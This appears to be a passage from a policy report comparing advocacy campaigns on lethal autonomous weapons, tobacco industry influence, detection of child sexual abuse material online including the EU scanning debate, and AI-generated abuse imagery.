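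The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons during 2027 and 2028. The expert group will draft it and then recommend whether the parties should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The mandate therefore does not guarantee a treaty, and every party keeps its veto. The one clear advance on the previous mandate is that the group must now draft an instrument rather than only the elements of one.

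The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called this a significant achievement. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters, in *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". In a forum that decides by consensus, the states that most want a result are the least able to walk away. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the treaty's supporters gave way in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

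### Why nobody has repeated the Ottawa move

The landmine campaign avoided the same veto by leaving the CCW for talks that Canada convened. Cluster munition campaigners did the same with the Oslo Process of 2007 and 2008. Campaigners on autonomous weapons have threatened to do so since at least 2019, but no government has yet invited others to negotiate outside the CCW.

One reason is that the absent states would matter more. Finnemore and Sikkink would call the United States, Russia, China and Israel critical states for this norm because they are among the technology's leading developers. Few armies would give up autonomy before their rivals did, because it keeps a drone useful when the enemy jams its signal. Human Rights Watch replies that a treaty could still influence states outside it by stigmatising the weapons, as earlier disarmament treaties did. The landmine record up to about 2022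 supports this argument, but the recent European withdrawals from the mine ban count against it. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that these withdrawals formed part of the background to the expert group's talks in March 2026.

Another reason is that the coalition includes many governments, but their commitment is weak. The French and German positions in November suggest that some states willing to negotiate inside the CCW would hesitate to join a treaty that Washington rejects. The new mandate also gives hesitant governments a respectable reason to wait until 2028. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that a new Oslo Process depends on whether those two years produce anything and, if they do not, whether the majority is willing to move the talks elsewhere.

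Negotiations could also start within the convention. In a briefing before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed to Article 8, which lets a majority of the parties, now at least 65, call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. The 70 parties that Human Rights Watch counted would be enough if they all asked for one. But a government commits itself to less by speaking in favour of negotiations than by formally requesting a conference over American and Russian objections. Article 8 also refers to the full participation of all the states at such a conference, which opponents would probably interpret as another consensus rule.

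### Pressure on the companies

AI companies also faced pressure over military work, though the campaign played a smaller part in it. In 2018 more than three thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's software to identify objects in drone footage. About a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract, and then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and other technologies mainly intended to injure people.

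The employees had leverage because Google was competing for scarce engineers who could easily find work elsewhere. Civil society supported them. ICRAC organised an open letter in which hundreds of academics backed the employees, and Laura Nolan, an engineer who had left Google over Maven, later became a spokesperson for the campaign. The demand for human control had circulated for five years by then, so the protesters had existing arguments to draw on, but there is little sign that the coalition started the revolt.

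Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025, citing global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead its development. Stop Killer Robots objected that the decision increased the risk of automated harm in war, policing, border control and surveillance. The campaign could not enforce a voluntary commitment, and Google's staff had lost much of their power. In 2024 the company had dismissed about fifty employees after protests against a contract with the Israeli government.

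By contrast, in early 2026 Anthropic refused to license its Claude models to the Pentagon for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. On 27 February the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred it from business with military contractors, and gave the armed forces six months to remove its models. OpenAI signed a replacement deal the same day. Hiebert cites reports that, hours after the designation, American forces used Claude in operations against Iran through a Palantir system that grew out of Project Maven, the programme Google had left.

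Anthropic's refusal overlaps with the campaign's demands, but the company gave a different reason. According to Hiebert, it insisted on its limit at least until its models could be relied on not to fire on civilians or friendly soldiers. Rosert and Sauer warned campaigners about this kind of argument because it loses force as the technology improves. An objection based on human dignity would still apply to a perfectly accurate model.

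Nothing in Hiebert's account suggests that campaigners prompted Anthropic's decision, but they did benefit from the publicity. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) noted that autonomous weapons had been at the centre of public attention a few weeks before the experts' March session. Anthropic lost far more by refusing than Motorola had by making its landmine pledge, yet the refusal probably did less to restrain the military, because a competitor was ready to take over. OpenAI said its own deal kept its models in the cloud and so out of weapons, which usually need to run software on board. The executive who oversaw OpenAI's robotics team resigned within days.

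On the five-stage scale, the campaign has reached "changed procedure", because governments created an expert group, opened a second forum in New York and must now draft an instrument. The campaign has not yet won a rule that binds any government. Google moved from "declared position" to "changed behaviour" when it left Maven, but it has since withdrawn its pledge. Anthropic also changed what it would supply, apparently without any push from the coalition.

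## Tobacco: treating an industry as the source of the harm

Landmine campaigners could blame the armies that buried the weapons, but tobacco campaigners found it harder to assign blame because smokers bought and lit their own cigarettes. For decades, companies, courts and many governments blamed smokers for their own illnesses. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, researchers, lawyers and health groups shifted the blame to the manufacturers, and a global treaty now requires governments to keep those manufacturers away from health policy. Some critics of AI companies want similar limits on those companies' role in policymaking.

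### How the companies kept the blame on smokers

The American surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey published a paper linking smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and a 1950 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed the link, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In 1952 *Reader's Digest* told a mass audience about the link in the article "Cancer by the carton". By 1954 demand for cigarettes was falling.

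*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), a paper comparing tobacco and technology companies, describes what the tobacco industry did next. Its executives signed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers that promised close cooperation with public health officials. They also set up a research body, later named the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 it had awarded more than $130 million in grants, which led to nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of that research was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of smoking. Lawyers often chose the projects, rejecting proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous and seeking out work on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools the council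 had funded.

From the 1950s to the mid-1990s, tobacco companies won nearly every case brought by individual smokers. Daynard and Gottlieb, in *Casting blame on the tobacco victim*, attribute this partly to aggressive attacks on the plaintiffs' own conduct. Friedman, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *Tobacco industry use of personal responsibility rhetoric in public relations and litigation*, found that the industry's favourite phrase, "freedom of choice", meant liberty in advertising but was used in court to mean that people who chose to smoke were solely to blame for their injuries.

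Governments that wanted to act mostly worked in partnership with the industry. Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri (2025) describe the British case in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. The Royal College of Physicians reported on the dangers of smoking in 1962, but ministers took advice from a committee that included scientists nominated by the industry, and they relied on voluntary agreements. The 1972 agreement provided for "health hints" on cigarette packs, such as "leave a long stub". Britain did not make warning labels compulsory until 1991, when it introduced warnings covering 6 percent of the pack, and it did so only because of a European directive that Margaret Thatcher's government had opposed.

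### Lawsuits open the files

In 1994 someone using the name "Mr. Butts" sent a few thousand pages of internal documents from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Glantz gave them to the university library. The company sued to get them back and lost, as UCSF Library's *Litigation Documents* recounts.

State attorneys general began their own lawsuits in the same year, led by Mississippi, Minnesota, Florida and Texas. They asked the companies to repay what the states had spent treating sick smokers. This avoided the companies' usual defence, that smokers had chosen to smoke, because the states were suing over their own costs. The states also had the money and patience to demand company files. Minnesota's 1998 settlement required the companies to put millions of documents in public depositories in Minneapolis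 and Guildford, England.

In November 1998, 46 other attorneys general signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the big American manufacturers. The companies agreed to pay the states every year, stop advertising on billboards, give up cartoons and other marketing aimed at young people, and publish their documents online. The agreement dissolved three industry research bodies, including the Council for Tobacco Research, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*. It also created the foundation now called Truth Initiative, which paid for a permanent archive at UCSF. *Open doorway to truth* puts the total released through the two settlements at about 70 million pages.

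The files showed that companies had known for decades that their products were addictive and caused cancer, and had designed cigarettes to be more addictive while denying it. The files also undermined the case for partnership with the industry. Gilmore and colleagues report that a 1989 planning document prepared for a major company in Britain shows the industry knew voluntary codes were ineffective. Companies promoted the codes anyway, to prevent binding rules and gain access to ministers. Their "youth smoking prevention" programmes had the same purpose.

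The public argument, which until then had been about what smokers knew, was now also about what companies knew and had hidden. Keck and Sikkink would call this accountability politics, because the industry had promised in 1954 to help protect the public's health. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the leading companies had broken racketeering law by misleading the public for years.

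Campaigners used these documents, which came mainly from an anonymous leaker and from public prosecutors with the power to compel disclosure, and were released forty years after the "Frank Statement". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) therefore cites tobacco as a reason to require transparency early. It notes that litigation brought out the information only after devastating consequences for public health.

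### What the WHO did and what the NGOs did

When governments called for a tobacco treaty in 1995, the World Health Organization (WHO) had never used its constitutional power to write treaties. Negotiations began in 1999 under a new director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, and the WHO adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in May 2003. The convention took effect in February 2005 and commits its members to measures such as tobacco taxes, smoke-free public places, pack warnings and advertising bans.

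The WHO supplied the meetings, the legal procedure and the staff. NGOs formed the Framework Convention Alliance, which grew to more than 500 organisations in over 100 countries. Its first director, Laurent Huber, describes the work in Huber and Arendt-Manning (2025), *WHO FCTC*. Members debated positions among themselves, then presented a common one to governments. They held seminars for delegates, lobbied in the corridors, displayed a "tobacco death clock", and published a bulletin every morning to shift votes on particular clauses. This work especially helped small health ministries, which could not send an expert on every subject. After the treaty opened for signature, Alliance members went door to door among the UN missions in New York, then gave small grants to national groups pushing for ratification.

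Huber has an obvious interest in the story, so the better witness is Gregory Jacob, a member of the American delegation who disagreed with many of the Alliance's positions. Jacob wrote that the NGOs "worked the halls masterfully" and had tremendous influence on the talks. (Someone unhappy with a treaty may also have reasons to credit it to lobbyists.)

*State Support*, a commentary on global health networks, gives governments more of the credit. The process could not start until governments approved it at the World Health Assembly. Canada was a strong supporter, and Brazil and Thailand saw a chance to lead. Governments had also funded the WHO in the 1990s to help create an alliance of NGOs. Both accounts can be true, because the Alliance depended on friendly states for its existence, and those states needed it to reach delegations they could not easily lobby themselves.

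The tobacco coalition stayed inside the UN system, which the landmine campaigners had left. As a result, its treaty gained nearly universal membership. By Huber and Arendt-Manning's count, 182 countries and the European Union have joined, including China, the largest cigarette market. But staying also led to a weaker text, with many recommendations and no means of enforcement.

Much of the enforcement therefore fell to the NGOs. *Civil society*, an article on health advocacy, describes how they write a "shadow report" when they think a government's official report is too favorable. At the treaty's conferences, the Alliance, now called the Global Alliance for Tobacco Control, also gives an Orchid award to governments that have stood out and a Dirty Ashtray to those that have worked against a strong treaty. ASH's *Mexico Wins Orchid Award from Global Alliance for Tobacco Control* (2025) reports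 that Mexico won an Orchid in November 2025 for a speech naming the industry as the biggest obstacle to progress.

### Article 5.3: keeping the industry out of the room

Article 5.3 of the convention requires members to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". This duty applies "in accordance with national law", which leaves governments some discretion. In 2008, the members unanimously adopted guidelines for applying the article, according to *Norms, rules and policy tools*.

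The guidelines start from the principle that the tobacco industry's interests conflict irreconcilably with those of public health. Officials should meet tobacco companies only when "strictly necessary" to regulate them, and should do so openly. Governments should refuse partnerships and non-binding agreements with the industry, avoid conflicts of interest among their own staff, and give the industry no preferential treatment. They should also regulate its charitable projects and treat state-owned tobacco companies like any others. *Tobacco Industry Engagement in the House of Commons* explains that these rules apply beyond health ministries, to anyone who contributes or could contribute to tobacco policy.

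It allows some contact. Gilmore and colleagues say a government may need to consult companies about how to carry out a rule, but should not let them help decide what the rule is.

By 2025, 102 countries had reported at least one measure in line with the guidelines, according to *Implementing the World Health Organization - Framework Convention on Tobacco Control Article 5.3*, a study of 17 Indian states. That is a little over half of the treaty's members, and one measure is a low standard. An assessment after the treaty's first decade placed the article among its least implemented provisions. Tobacco companies have adapted by working through front groups and by approaching trade or finance officials who know little about the rule. They also now sell e-cigarettes, which gives them a new argument for being included in policy discussions.

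NGOs try to measure compliance with the guidelines. For the *SEATCA Tobacco Industry Interference Index*, Assunta and Dorotheo (2015) sent a score sheet based on the guidelines to correspondents in seven Southeast Asian countries. The scores showed the least interference in Brunei and the most in Indonesia. Countries with a lot of unnecessary contact between officials and companies also had more industry influence over policy, but the same correspondents scored both, so their general opinion of a government may account for some of the correlation.

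The index is now global, but it scores only how officials deal with the industry, so a government can do badly on it even as fewer of its citizens smoke. Researchers at the University of Otago noted that New Zealand had dropped from second place to 53rd shortly before it received a Dirty Ashtray in November 2025. CAPHRA, a group that promotes vaping as a safer substitute for smoking, objected that the country's smoking rate, 6.8 percent, was among the lowest in the world.

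### Did the treaty reduce smoking?

The policies in the treaty work where governments fully carry them out. It is harder to tell whether the treaty itself made a difference, because nearly every country joined and there is no good comparison group. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019), published in the medical journal *BMJ*, is the most careful attempt to find out. It uses cigarette consumption figures for 71 countries from 1970 to 2015, covering more than 95 percent of world consumption. It avoids an older dataset whose compilers had smoothed the numbers, since smoothing hides the sudden breaks the study was designed to detect.

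They then estimated in two ways what would have happened without the treaty. First, they used an interrupted time series to test whether the yearly change in cigarettes per adult shifted in level or trend after 2003. Second, they fitted an "event model" to the years before 2003, relating consumption to a country's economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development. They used those factors to predict consumption over the following decade and compared the prediction with actual consumption.

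Global consumption had been falling since about 1985, and neither method found that it fell faster after 2003. Moving the starting point to 1999, or to the year each country became bound, did not change this. But the event model showed that by 2013 adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while adults in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more. The time series confirmed the extra decline for Europe but not for high-income countries as a group.

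The global null result is also imprecise. In 2008 the average adult smoked 150 more cigarettes than the event model predicted, but only a gap of more than 364 would have fallen outside the 95 percent range. The analysis could therefore have missed a fairly large effect in either direction.

Hoffman and colleagues suggest that European Union entry rules forced new members to adopt strict tobacco laws, while rising incomes made cigarettes affordable in Asia. They also suggest that companies may have moved their marketing to countries with weaker rules, in which case the treaty may have pushed some of the harm onto poorer people, but they did not test this. They acknowledge that ten years may be too short, that their data left out chewing tobacco, water pipes and loose tobacco, and that they could not prove causation.

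Yach, Latif and Yurekli (2019) replied in *Do more to end smoking among the 1.3 billion tobacco users*. They agreed with the overall conclusion, but said the study had neglected the long-term value of treaties and the difficulty of applying rules designed in rich countries elsewhere. Pack warnings do little in India, for example, where shops sell cigarettes singly. They also wanted more emphasis on quitting and on less harmful products. Derek Yach had helped develop the treaty at the WHO, but by then ran a foundation that had received $80 million from Philip Morris International in 2018 and the same again in 2019. The three disclosed the money and said that the company had no control over how the foundation spent it. Article 5.3 exists to make officials wary of this sort of relationship, though the point about single cigarettes is still right.

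*Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention* (Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) counted smokers instead of cigarettes and reached a different answer. It compared trends before and after ratification in 170 countries, excluding China, and found 24 million fewer smokers under 25 after ten years than if earlier trends had continued, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 million to 47.6 million. The effect was about twice as large in the 23 countries that had also raised tobacco taxes substantially.

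The studies disagree about where the gains were. Paraje and colleagues found the biggest improvement among the young in the poorest countries and a slowdown in the rich ones, close to the reverse of the *BMJ* result. China does not explain the difference, since Hoffman and colleagues found the same global result when they excluded it. Fewer young people may have taken up smoking while existing smokers with more money smoked more, but neither study can show that. Together, the studies support the modest conclusion that the treaty did most where governments used it to pass and enforce strong measures at home.

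### Are AI companies like tobacco companies?

Abdalla and Abdalla make the best-known case that large technology firms resemble tobacco companies. They argue that tobacco companies funded universities to look responsible, influence the institutions, steer individual scientists and find sympathetic academics to use in policy fights, and that technology firms' funding can serve the same four ends. As evidence, they cite Google's leaked instruction to its scientists to "strike a positive tone". They also cite the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed body that the human rights group Access Now left after concluding that it had not changed its corporate members' attitudes. They add that Google had dismissed critical research because a rival, Oracle, had funded the group behind it.

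"The Grey Hoodie Project" examined the funding of computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding could be established, 77 (52 percent) had received money directly from one of fourteen large technology companies. Among those who had published on AI ethics, the figure was 19 of 33 (58 percent). Including student fellowships and past jobs raised the shares to 84 percent for all faculty and 97 percent for the ethics group.

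These numbers need care. They leave out everyone whose funding was unknown, and as shares of all faculty the direct-funding figures fall to 29 and 39 percent. The paper's own tables also show that 48 of 83 AI researchers, again 58 percent, had direct company funding. So the companies were paying for AI research in general, and the data give no sign that they singled out ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that they did. They say they cannot prove intent, because no lawsuit has opened the companies' files as lawsuits opened the tobacco industry's, and that money can bend research without any plan behind it. (Lawsuits over chatbots may yet produce such files.)

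*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares calls to wait for more evidence before regulating AI with the tobacco industry's strategy of delay, and notes that some of these calls come from authors with undisclosed industry ties. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that manipulation of research on digital technology is already well underway. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers AI unusually prone to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulation, but takes this as a warning against legislating in haste.

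There are serious objections to the comparison with tobacco. Cigarettes kill millions of people a year and have no benefit to weigh against those deaths, while AI helps people write, program and do science. Tobacco researchers could also compare how much people smoked with how often they got cancer. Nobody can measure "AI use" that way, because a hiring filter, an image generator and a chatbot harm people in different ways, if they do. Abdalla and Abdalla accept much of this. They add that academics often cannot study a company's system without its permission, so even critics may need to deal with the company.

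The other difficulty is that many governments want AI companies to grow, and some agencies, like the Pentagon, buy from them. Governments with a stake in tobacco sales have regulated tobacco poorly. In China, state-owned companies supply most cigarettes, and smoking among young people rose in the decade after the country ratified the WHO tobacco treaty.

Gilmore and colleagues respond to the point about benefits by arguing that the conflict is between a company's duty to maximise profit and a government's duty to the public, and that the product determines only how much damage results from ignoring it. That seems right, but it does not settle which remedies suit AI. Article 5.3 rules out any incentives for the tobacco industry because its products kill, and few people would apply that to AI. Its transparency requirements and its caution about voluntary agreements do not depend on the product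 being lethal. Regulators could still ask a developer how its frontier model works, disclose that they had done so, and keep the company from drafting the rule. That would be a considerable change in AI policy, where companies help to write the standards and also spend heavily on elections.

On the five-stage scale, tobacco control reached "adopted rule" almost everywhere, through the treaty and, in the United States, the 1998 settlement. It only partly reached "changed behaviour". American companies closed their research bodies, opened their files and took down their billboards, and smoking fell in many countries, but the industry kept selling wherever the rules were weaker.

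## Online child protection: hotlines, shared databases and police

Organisations that fight child sexual abuse online work closely with internet companies, whereas tobacco campaigners learned to distrust partnership with the industry. Internet companies fund some of these organisations, supply most of their leads and help to govern them. Together with police forces, the organisations built a worldwide system for finding and removing child sexual abuse material (CSAM), though no treaty obliges any company to look for it.

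### A threat from the police

In August 1996 London's Metropolitan Police sent British internet providers a list of newsgroups (online discussion boards) that it believed carried illegal pornography, and hinted at prosecution if they kept hosting them. The threat was credible because British law already made it a crime to possess or distribute an indecent photograph of a child. Within weeks the industry had agreed with the police and the government to create a hotline, and the internet entrepreneur Peter Dawe set up the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) to run it. The public would report images, IWF analysts would judge them, and providers would take down the illegal ones. By the IWF's count, Britain hosted 18 percent of the known material in 1996 and has hosted less than 1 percent since 2003, though much of it moved to servers abroad.

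The American counterpart is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private charity founded in 1984 and funded largely by the federal government. It opened the CyberTipline, a reporting channel, in 1998. US law requires online companies to report CSAM there once they know about it, but does not require them to search for it. Because the largest platforms are American, most of the 20.5 million reports the CyberTipline received in 2024 were about users outside the United States.

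Congress had a constitutional reason to let companies choose whether to search. Prosecutors need the searches to be voluntary, because if the government required them, a court could treat the companies as its agents and throw out evidence they had found without a warrant. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that NCMEC itself counts as a government body or agent for this purpose.

### Digital fingerprints

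The main tool is the hash, a short string of numbers that software computes from a file to identify it. An ordinary hash changes completely if even one pixel is different. In 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which can still match a picture after small changes. It shrinks the picture to a standard size, removes the colour, divides it into a grid and records how the brightness changes within each square. If two pictures give nearly the same numbers, the software reports a match.

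The IWF and NCMEC compile lists of hashes from images that their analysts have confirmed as child sexual abuse material, so a company can search for pictures that it could not lawfully collect. Matching cannot find new images, whether photographed or AI-generated. To find those, companies use classifiers, which estimate what a picture shows and make more mistakes than matching does.

Other bodies connect the companies, charities, governments and police involved. AOL, Microsoft, Yahoo and two other companies started the Tech Coalition in 2006, and since 2023 its Lantern programme has let members warn one another about accounts linked to abuse. The WeProtect Global Alliance brings together about a hundred governments with companies and charities. It promotes voluntary principles that five governments published in 2020 after consulting six technology companies. Interpol runs a database in which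 police from dozens of countries compare seized images to identify victims. Europol, the EU's police agency, passes CyberTipline reports to many of its member states.

### One report, from upload to arrest

Suppose a man in Germany sends a known abuse image through an unencrypted American messaging service. The company's software matches the image to a listed hash, and an employee may look at the file to confirm the match. The company closes the account and sends NCMEC the file, the account details and the internet address he used.

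NCMEC's staff trace the address to Germany, check for earlier reports about the same account and forward everything to the German federal police. Officers then ask the man's internet provider which customer was using that address at the time. Providers often delete such records within days, after which police cannot link the address to a customer. If the provider still has the record, a judge can authorise a search of the home, where police may find thousands of images, some of them new. Specialists load these into Interpol's database and look for clues to where the child is, such as a school uniform or a wall socket. After analysts add the new images to the hash lists, companies in any country can use the lists to detect copies.

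None of the participants could do this alone. The company can see the message, but only police can search a house, and they have no general view of private services. The charity can lawfully handle the images but needs the others to send them. Because older teenagers can look like adults, IWF analysts also often ask British or foreign police to confirm that the person shown was under 18.

The IWF assessed 451,210 reports in 2025, one every 70 seconds, and its analysts confirmed 311,610 as CSAM or linked to it (IWF, 2026). The organisation warns that these figures do not measure how common the material is worldwide, since they include what its own staff went looking for. Trained people have to check the reports because nearly a third were not confirmed.

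A 2024 study from the Stanford Internet Observatory, *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, found that American police could not keep up with CyberTipline reports or easily tell which were urgent. Some companies did not state whether an employee had viewed the reported file, and without that information officers may need a warrant to open it.

### Private bodies with public powers

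Keck and Sikkink associated successful campaigns with bodily harm to vulnerable victims and an obvious wrongdoer. The campaign against child sexual abuse material (CSAM) meets both conditions unusually clearly. Nearly every government has accepted the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, and no lobby defends the images. This consensus has let private organisations do work that would normally need a statute and a court.

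Legal scholars object to how little oversight the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) receives. Emily Laidlaw's *Regulating Speech in Cyberspace* (2015) examines the IWF as a private gatekeeper with power over what people can read but without the duties of a public authority. T. J. McIntyre made a similar criticism of the secret lists of web addresses that British providers block. In December 2008 the IWF listed a Wikipedia page because it showed the cover of a 1976 album by the rock band Scorpions, which pictured a naked girl. Many British users then could not edit Wikipedia. The IWF reversed the decision after four days, but few blocked sites could draw as much attention to their case as Wikipedia did.

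The IWF responded by commissioning a human rights audit from Ken Macdonald, a former chief prosecutor, who concluded in 2014 that it was carrying out public functions and should meet public standards. It then appointed a retired judge as its inspector. The companies have changed less. In 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* on a father who had photographed his small son's infected groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company closed his account and reported him. Police cleared him, but Google would not restore the account.

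Industry funding is the other worry, because a hotline that depends on membership fees can easily press its members to delete images but may hesitate to criticise their products. The IWF partly allays this worry by campaigning for laws and design changes that many of its members would rather avoid. The companies also do not profit from CSAM the way cigarette makers profit from cigarettes. But campaigners can have a financial interest in stricter rules. Thorn, an American charity that lobbied for scanning rules in Europe, sells scanning software.

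### Scanning private messages in the EU

In December 2020, European confidentiality rules for telephone calls began to cover messaging apps, which left companies without a clear right to scan messages. The EU passed a temporary exemption in 2021. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent Child Sexual Abuse Regulation, which critics call "Chat Control". It would have let authorities order services to detect CSAM and grooming, in which adults approach children online to abuse them. The orders could have covered end-to-end encrypted chats, which only the sender and recipient can read. The proposal would also create an EU Centre to do much of what NCMEC does.

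Child-protection groups, including the IWF and Eurochild, a network of children's organisations, support a permanent legal basis for detection. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), the IWF argues that software for matching known images is effective, is already in use and respects privacy. Eurochild has circulated a coalition statement asking that companies also be allowed to look for grooming.

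The opposing coalition includes digital-rights groups, lawyers and computer scientists. By 1 December 2026, 594 researchers had signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning (The Brussels Times, *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal*, 2026). They warn that an error rate of a few percent would expose the private data of millions of innocent people, and that attackers could deliberately trigger false matches. They compare the plan to "installing a camera in every living room" to detect domestic disputes.

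An error rate of a few percent is plausible for software that looks for new images or grooming. For known images, PhotoDNA's developers have claimed about one error in 50 billion. The researchers also dispute the precision of this matching, and outsiders have had few ways to check it. According to Alexandersson's *Chat Control 2* (2026), companies that scan under the temporary rules must publish their hits and false positives from February 2027, which should provide better evidence.

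Supporters of scanning have also cited weak numbers. The centre-right EPP Group's *Immediate child protection online is essential* said up to 55,000 reports a day were lost while the exemption had lapsed. The CyberTipline averaged about 56,000 reports a day worldwide in 2024, so the EU's share must be far smaller. The group's other claim, that up to 99 percent of reports have come from companies' voluntary searches, is easier to believe and more important.

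Accurate scanning could still be unlawful. The German Bar Association says mass surveillance does not become lawful just because providers do it voluntarily, according to Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026). It wants searches only with concrete suspicion and a judge's order. But a scan is often the first source of suspicion, so this standard would miss many offenders whom nobody has noticed.

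The EU's institutions disagree about whether scanning should be compulsory. Member governments could not agree on mandatory scanning orders, and Denmark, which was chairing their talks, dropped them in autumn 2025. Pingen (2025), in *CSAM Regulation*, attributes this to opposition from several governments, including Germany's, and to fears of mass surveillance. The governments settled on making voluntary scanning permanent. Large technology companies broadly welcomed that, according to Euronews (2025), while the former Pirate Party MEP Patrick Breyer called it a "Trojan Horse". Parliament prefers compulsory searches, but only of particular users.

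| Question | Most member governments | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Whose messages? | Anyone's, on a service that chooses to scan | Specific users |
| Who decides? | The company, with some official oversight | A judge |
| What may it look for? | At least nine want known images, new images and grooming; others want less | Known images only |

The temporary exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026 because of this disagreement. Parliament had offered to extend it only for known images and material someone had flagged, talks failed, and MEPs voted the extension down by 311 to 228. In July both sides accepted a replacement that runs until 3 April 2028 and leaves out end-to-end encrypted chats, according to CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026). Reuter lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo as the companies that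 scan voluntarily.

Negotiators have agreed on most of the rest of the permanent law. The Council of the EU's June note, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), records provisional agreement that no provider would have to decrypt messages. The EU Centre would have a fundamental rights officer and would discard manifestly unfounded reports, which partly addresses the scholars' complaints about hotlines. But companies that report a user would have to wait six months before telling that user.

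A sixth round of talks at the end of September again failed to produce agreement on private messages, which Breyer (2026), in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*, credited to civil society and a firm Parliament. Ireland, which now chairs the governments' talks, has since proposed deleting the voluntary rules' explicit protection of encrypted chats. The German lawyers fear that this would permit client-side scanning, in which software checks a message on the phone before encrypting it. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*, reported that the IWF urged Ireland on 2 December to reach agreement "without delay". The next round is set for 8 December. If it fails, the temporary rules continue to apply until 2028, so neither side has to give way yet.

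In June the same institutions did agree on a criminal law directive that creates new technology-related offences and gives prosecutors more time to bring cases, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). The directive targets offenders, whereas the regulation would affect everyone who sends a message.

### What companies would and would not do

Companies cooperated in the 1990s because possessing the images was already illegal and a police force had threatened to enforce the law. Cooperation remained easy afterwards, because a mainstream platform loses no law-abiding customers by deleting CSAM and can use hash lists instead of judging images itself. A few very large platforms carried most of the traffic, so the coalition could cover much of the internet by persuading only a few firms.

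Cooperation has been much weaker where it would change a product that customers value. In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos against hash lists before uploading them to its cloud storage. Security researchers and digital-rights groups protested, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. The following year it sent the CyberTipline 267 reports, while Facebook sent 17.8 million. But Facebook's owner, Meta, then began encrypting personal messages on Messenger by default, over the objections of NCMEC and several governments. In 2024 police chiefs from 32 European countries called for action against such encryption, without success. In Britain, where the police threat of 1996 had worked quickly, the regulator Ofcom said in November 2026 that it has no power to order scanning on people's devices. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports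 that Ofcom's new rules will require large platforms to look for CSAM, including unknown material, but only in what users share publicly.

On the five-stage scale, the coalition reached "changed behaviour" for known abuse images on large, unencrypted services, and hosting of abuse material in Britain fell far enough for outsiders to see it. The coalition also reached "adopted rule" with the American duty to report. The EU permits scanning of private messages only temporarily, and the permission does not cover encrypted chats.

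## AI-generated child abuse imagery: pledges first, then criminal law

Hash lists cannot catch newly generated images, and by 2023 AI image generators could produce realistic abuse imagery (AI-CSAM). The groups behind the hotlines therefore began to press the companies that build the generators as well as the platforms that carry the images. Most large AI developers gave them a pledge within a year. New criminal laws took longer and target offenders, while developers are still bound mostly by their own pledges.

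### Real children and product design

The IWF began monitoring AI imagery in early 2023 and published its first report on the subject that October. Its analysts studied a dark web forum where, as PoliticsHome reported, users posted about 20,000 AI-generated images in one month. The analysts assessed a little over half of them and judged just under 3,000 to be criminal.

Campaigners first had to answer the objection that nobody had abused a child to make these pictures. A British parliamentarian quoted by PoliticsHome complained that "a surprising number of people think that AI abuse is a victimless crime". The Internet Watch Foundation's best reply is that the images can depict real survivors of abuse. According to *Harm without limits* (2026), its third major report on the subject, its analysts can often tell that an image is synthetic only because they recognise the child from earlier abuse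 imagery and know the scene never happened.

Police and prosecutors added other arguments. In July 2023 Graeme Biggar, who then led Britain's National Crime Agency, warned that viewing abuse images, real or AI-made, increases the risk that offenders will go on to abuse children. That September the attorneys general of all fifty American states urged Congress to set up an expert commission on AI and child exploitation. Investigators also feared that they would waste time searching for children who do not exist and miss some real victims. Biggar's claim is harder to prove than the harm to a recognisable victim, and American courts have not accepted it as a reason to ban wholly artificial images.

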